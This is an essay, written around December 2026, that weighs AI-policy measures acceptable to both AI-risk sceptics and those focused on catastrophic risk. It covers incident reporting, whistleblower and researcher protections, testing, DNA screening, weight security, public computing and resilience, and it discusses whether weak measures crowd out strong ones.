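On 24 September 2024, five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 17 academics published a list of steps they would accept. They included Arvind Narayanan and Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that lawmakers should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policy. The following February, Li called more bluntly for policy based on "science, not science fiction" (Kowatek, *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on ‘science’*, 2025).

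The academics did not recommend waiting, however. They expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future. They favoured transparency requirements, reports of misuse, stronger defences and tests that give early warning, and they suggested a registry of capable models. In July 2025, all 17 and three colleagues made more specific recommendations. They also acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation.

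Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz also wanted policy based on evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes his view that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks". Casado would leave the rules alone until researchers had found the evidence, while the academics wanted rules that make companies produce it, since the companies hold much of it.

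The table shows the main cost of each measure and how far governments had got by early December 2026.

| Measure | Main cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Developers' staff time | Law in California and the EU; New York follows on 1 January 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection | Employers lose some control over secrets | Limited protection in California; federal proposals pending |
| Legal protection for researchers | Developers must tell researchers from attackers | Absent from the California and New York laws |
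| Public testing institutes | Public money for specialist staff | Running in Britain, the United States and the EU |
| DNA screening | Delays and false alarms for buyers | Trump's AI Action Plan would tie it to federal research money |
| Cyber defence | Repair work for owners of old systems | Scattered public and private programmes |
| Published safety plans | Developers' staff time | Law in California; New York follows on 1 January 2027 |
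| Security of weights | Slower work inside the company | Duty in the EU for closed models in the systemic-risk tier |
| Public computing | Public money for chips and electricity | Planned in California |
| Outside testing | Fees, staff time and possibly lost sales | Audit law in Illinois; voluntary federal accord |

### Worth their cost at zero existential risk

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that incident reports should cover the theft of a model, unauthorised access and the accidental release of weights. Because different models often share a weakness, one company's report can warn the others. The "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" teams agreed in a joint text in Asterisk that information about safety incidents should reach the public quickly.

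People who are not concerned about extinction also want information about AI companies' security incidents. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent incidents while investigating possible violations of consumer-protection law (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The existing laws are weak because of their definitions, and California's is so narrow that it may not cover the attack on Hugging Face. A duty to report any unauthorised entry into someone else's computers would add little burden, and nobody would have to judge whether the entry made a catastrophe more likely.

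Whistleblower protection stops an employer from punishing people who report a danger. When Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of "AI 2027", left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the demand after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that most American whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law, but that many of the things AI employees worry about are legal.

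California protects safety disclosures only if the danger is catastrophic. A bill by Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal law has used that standard for government employees for decades. Grassley's bill would do more about ordinary harms, since it could cover an employee who warns about a product that harms a few children. Kapoor and Narayanan, both sceptics, supported stronger protection in the joint text, as did Kokotajlo. In June 2026 Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished by the start of December.

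Legal protection for outside researchers may be the least burdensome measure on the list. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher has to try to get around its refusals, which usually breaks the developer's terms of service. The developer can then close the account or sue. In 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour that would shield from legal action anyone who follows agreed rules and reports flaws responsibly. American law already gives security researchers some such protection. The 17 academics backed the idea in 2025, as did both sides of the joint text. A criminal could pose as a researcher, but the rules could require people to register before they start.

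Governments have gone further with public testing institutes. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration kept an American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their staff can test models for dangers that involve classified information, which private testers may not be allowed to see. The British institute also measures how quickly open models catch up in hacking, which can help banks decide how fast to repair their software. Both sides of the joint text wanted governments to build this expertise, and the main cost is salaries.

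Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is before shipping anything suspicious. Jeremy Howard and his opponents in the licensing debate agreed on this measure in 2023. If worldwide screening cost $50 million a year, it would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of a $100 billion outbreak by 0.05 percentage points, whether the customer had learned the recipe from an AI model or a textbook.

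Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for several layers of defence because scientists have now used AI to produce new viruses, and a screen for known sequences might miss a new one. The policy in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is also limited, since it would bind institutions that take federal research money but not private buyers.

Cyber defence ranges from faster software updates to AI that searches a hospital's systems for flaws. The 2024 call supports it, and the joint text adds that defenders can use AI against attacks that AI makes easier. Ransomware already does enough damage to justify much of the work. Private owners may still do too little, because they pay for the repairs but bear only some of the losses. The think tank IFP makes a similar point about AI laboratories, whose incentives to prevent misuse could be small compared with the risk to the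 public. "Cyber defence" can also describe almost any purchase of software, so whether both sides could support it has to be judged project by project.

### Backed for different reasons

Published safety plans have less obvious ordinary benefits. A plan for handling catastrophic dangers is of little use to someone who thinks they are negligible, but writing one costs a large company almost nothing. Free-market writers accepted California's version because it required little, and safety groups accepted it as a first step. The 17 academics wanted companies to disclose their practices to the public as well as to governments, because citizens, journalists and researchers are often the first to identify harm.

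A company can protect its weights by limiting who may copy the files, restricting how much data leaves its servers, and watching for unusual access. Basic precautions are worth the cost for any model that was expensive to train. Stopping a foreign intelligence service costs far more and slows the company's own researchers, so it makes sense only if a theft would do great harm. People focused on AI risk expect that harm from misuse or loss of control, while many Republicans expect it from China. The 2024 call mentions reporting thefts but does not propose security standards. Supporters of open models can accept such standards if they apply only to weights the owner wants to keep private.

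In a public computing programme, a government buys or rents chips for researchers to use. SB 53 provides for a plan, due by 1 January 2027, for the CalCompute cluster that SB 1047 had also proposed. Most academic work needs much less computing power than a frontier training run. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on ten billion tokens would cost about $17,000, so $17 million would pay for a thousand such experiments. Academics want the chips to study AI without depending on a company, and safety researchers want independent people to look for hidden faults. Neither reason depends on a view about extinction risk. Still, a free-market sceptic may object to the spending, and someone who wants AI to advance more slowly may not want to subsidise it.

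### Agreed only in name

Nearly everyone in the dispute supports testing, but they disagree about what should happen when a model fails. The academics wanted governments to encourage tests before release and testers to publish the conditions they worked under, such as whether the developer paid them, how much time and access they had, and whether they could report bad results. The joint text calls for independent auditors during and after training but leaves out what should follow from their findings. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that provides for outside auditors and an independent committee to review their work, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The accord is voluntary, while Amodei wants mandatory tests, and the FRONTIER Act would let an official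 halt a release.

A test's cost to the developer depends on its consequences. If a test leads only to a published report, the developer might spend $1 million on it. If a failed test led to a 45-day suspension of a model that earned half of Anthropic's reported annual revenue of $65 billion, the company would lose about $4 billion in sales. A sceptic can reasonably support the first kind of test and oppose the second. Publishing test conditions is clearly a no-regret measure, but a power to block a model is not.

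Bommasani and colleagues proposed that researchers and officials write a "blueprint" setting out in advance which policy responses would follow from possible findings, such as a particular ability or a demonstrated harm. For example, they might agree that a developer must withhold a model's weights if three independent teams find that it helps novices make a known pathogen. A sceptic could sign because she expects no model to meet the condition, while someone worried about the risk could sign because he expects one to meet it soon. They would still have to agree on what counts as help, which is roughly what the dispute over testing is already about.

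Interest in "resilience" is also growing. Searches for "AI resilience" in Britain rose by 4,500% in a year, and the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the most developed case for resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They announced a new research organisation, STABL, in November.

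Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI on two scales, how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and professional habits. Many AI executives take only the power seriously. In the researchers' view, so do some of the industry's strongest critics, because they rely mainly on slowing AI down. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and want to protect existing institutions from change. The missing quadrant is for people who take both seriously.

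Kapoor and colleagues argue for resilience because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, society can't depend on keeping the models away from attackers or on training them to behave well. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that closed models are not fully secure either. Better defences help whichever model an attacker uses, and even when the attacker uses none, so they are good candidates for no-regret measures. They do less for someone who fears an AI that can outplan every defender, although Kapoor and colleagues want resilience alongside work on alignment, and they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

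In practice, "resilience" can justify opposite advice. The joint text recommends using AI to strengthen defences, while Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. An electricity company could cite resilience as a reason to install an AI system or to remove one. The joint text is clearer that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons and data centres. This narrower rule makes sense even if there is no existential risk, because today's models still make mistakes.

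### Whether weak measures replace strong ones

Many risk-focused people worry that politicians will pass a reporting law, announce that they have dealt with AI, and move on. This would be most dangerous if time is short. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and will then be able to do things that sceptics' calculations rule out. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy. On that view, modest measures may be enough permanently.

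The worry has some support from New York, which dropped a ban on dangerous releases in favour of California's milder language. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026, the same month as the voluntary accord, but this does not show that the accord weakened support for the bills.

In California, however, a weak law did not use up the governor's willingness to act. Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, and 14 months later, after a run of incidents, he was recommending independent testing and emergency shutdowns. It is not clear that the law caused this change, since it was OpenAI that made the attack on Hugging Face public.

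In practice, the alternative to a weak federal law is often no law. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and any bill that Trump vetoed would need even more. A measure with no Republican support would therefore fail. Risk-focused legislators can still refuse to trade away stronger rules, for example by rejecting a reporting law that also stops the states from doing more.

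### Whether reporting leads to control

Some sceptics oppose reporting because they expect that an agency with a list of developers, a staff and a stream of alarming reports will ask for the power to act on them. California's move from SB 53 to proposed shutdown orders fits that prediction. Some supporters of transparency want it to lead to such powers. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discussed his team's newer plan, in which the United States and China open their AI research to each other to prevent a race. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the two countries would make a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement and delay superintelligence until 2040.

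The sceptics are right that reports make government control easier. But governments can impose control without reports, as the Commerce Department did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. A company with a record of independent test results could have shown it to officials or a judge. Public reports can also help the sceptics' case, because years of tests that found nothing dangerous would be good evidence against stricter rules.

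Legislators could also limit the scope and duration of a reporting law. SB 53 leaves changes to its definitions to the legislature, so no agency can extend it to smaller companies. A federal reporting duty could expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, as preemption would have done under the draft Great American AI Act. Risk-focused groups would then have to accept that the duty might lapse after a few quiet years, just when they expected the most dangerous models to arrive.
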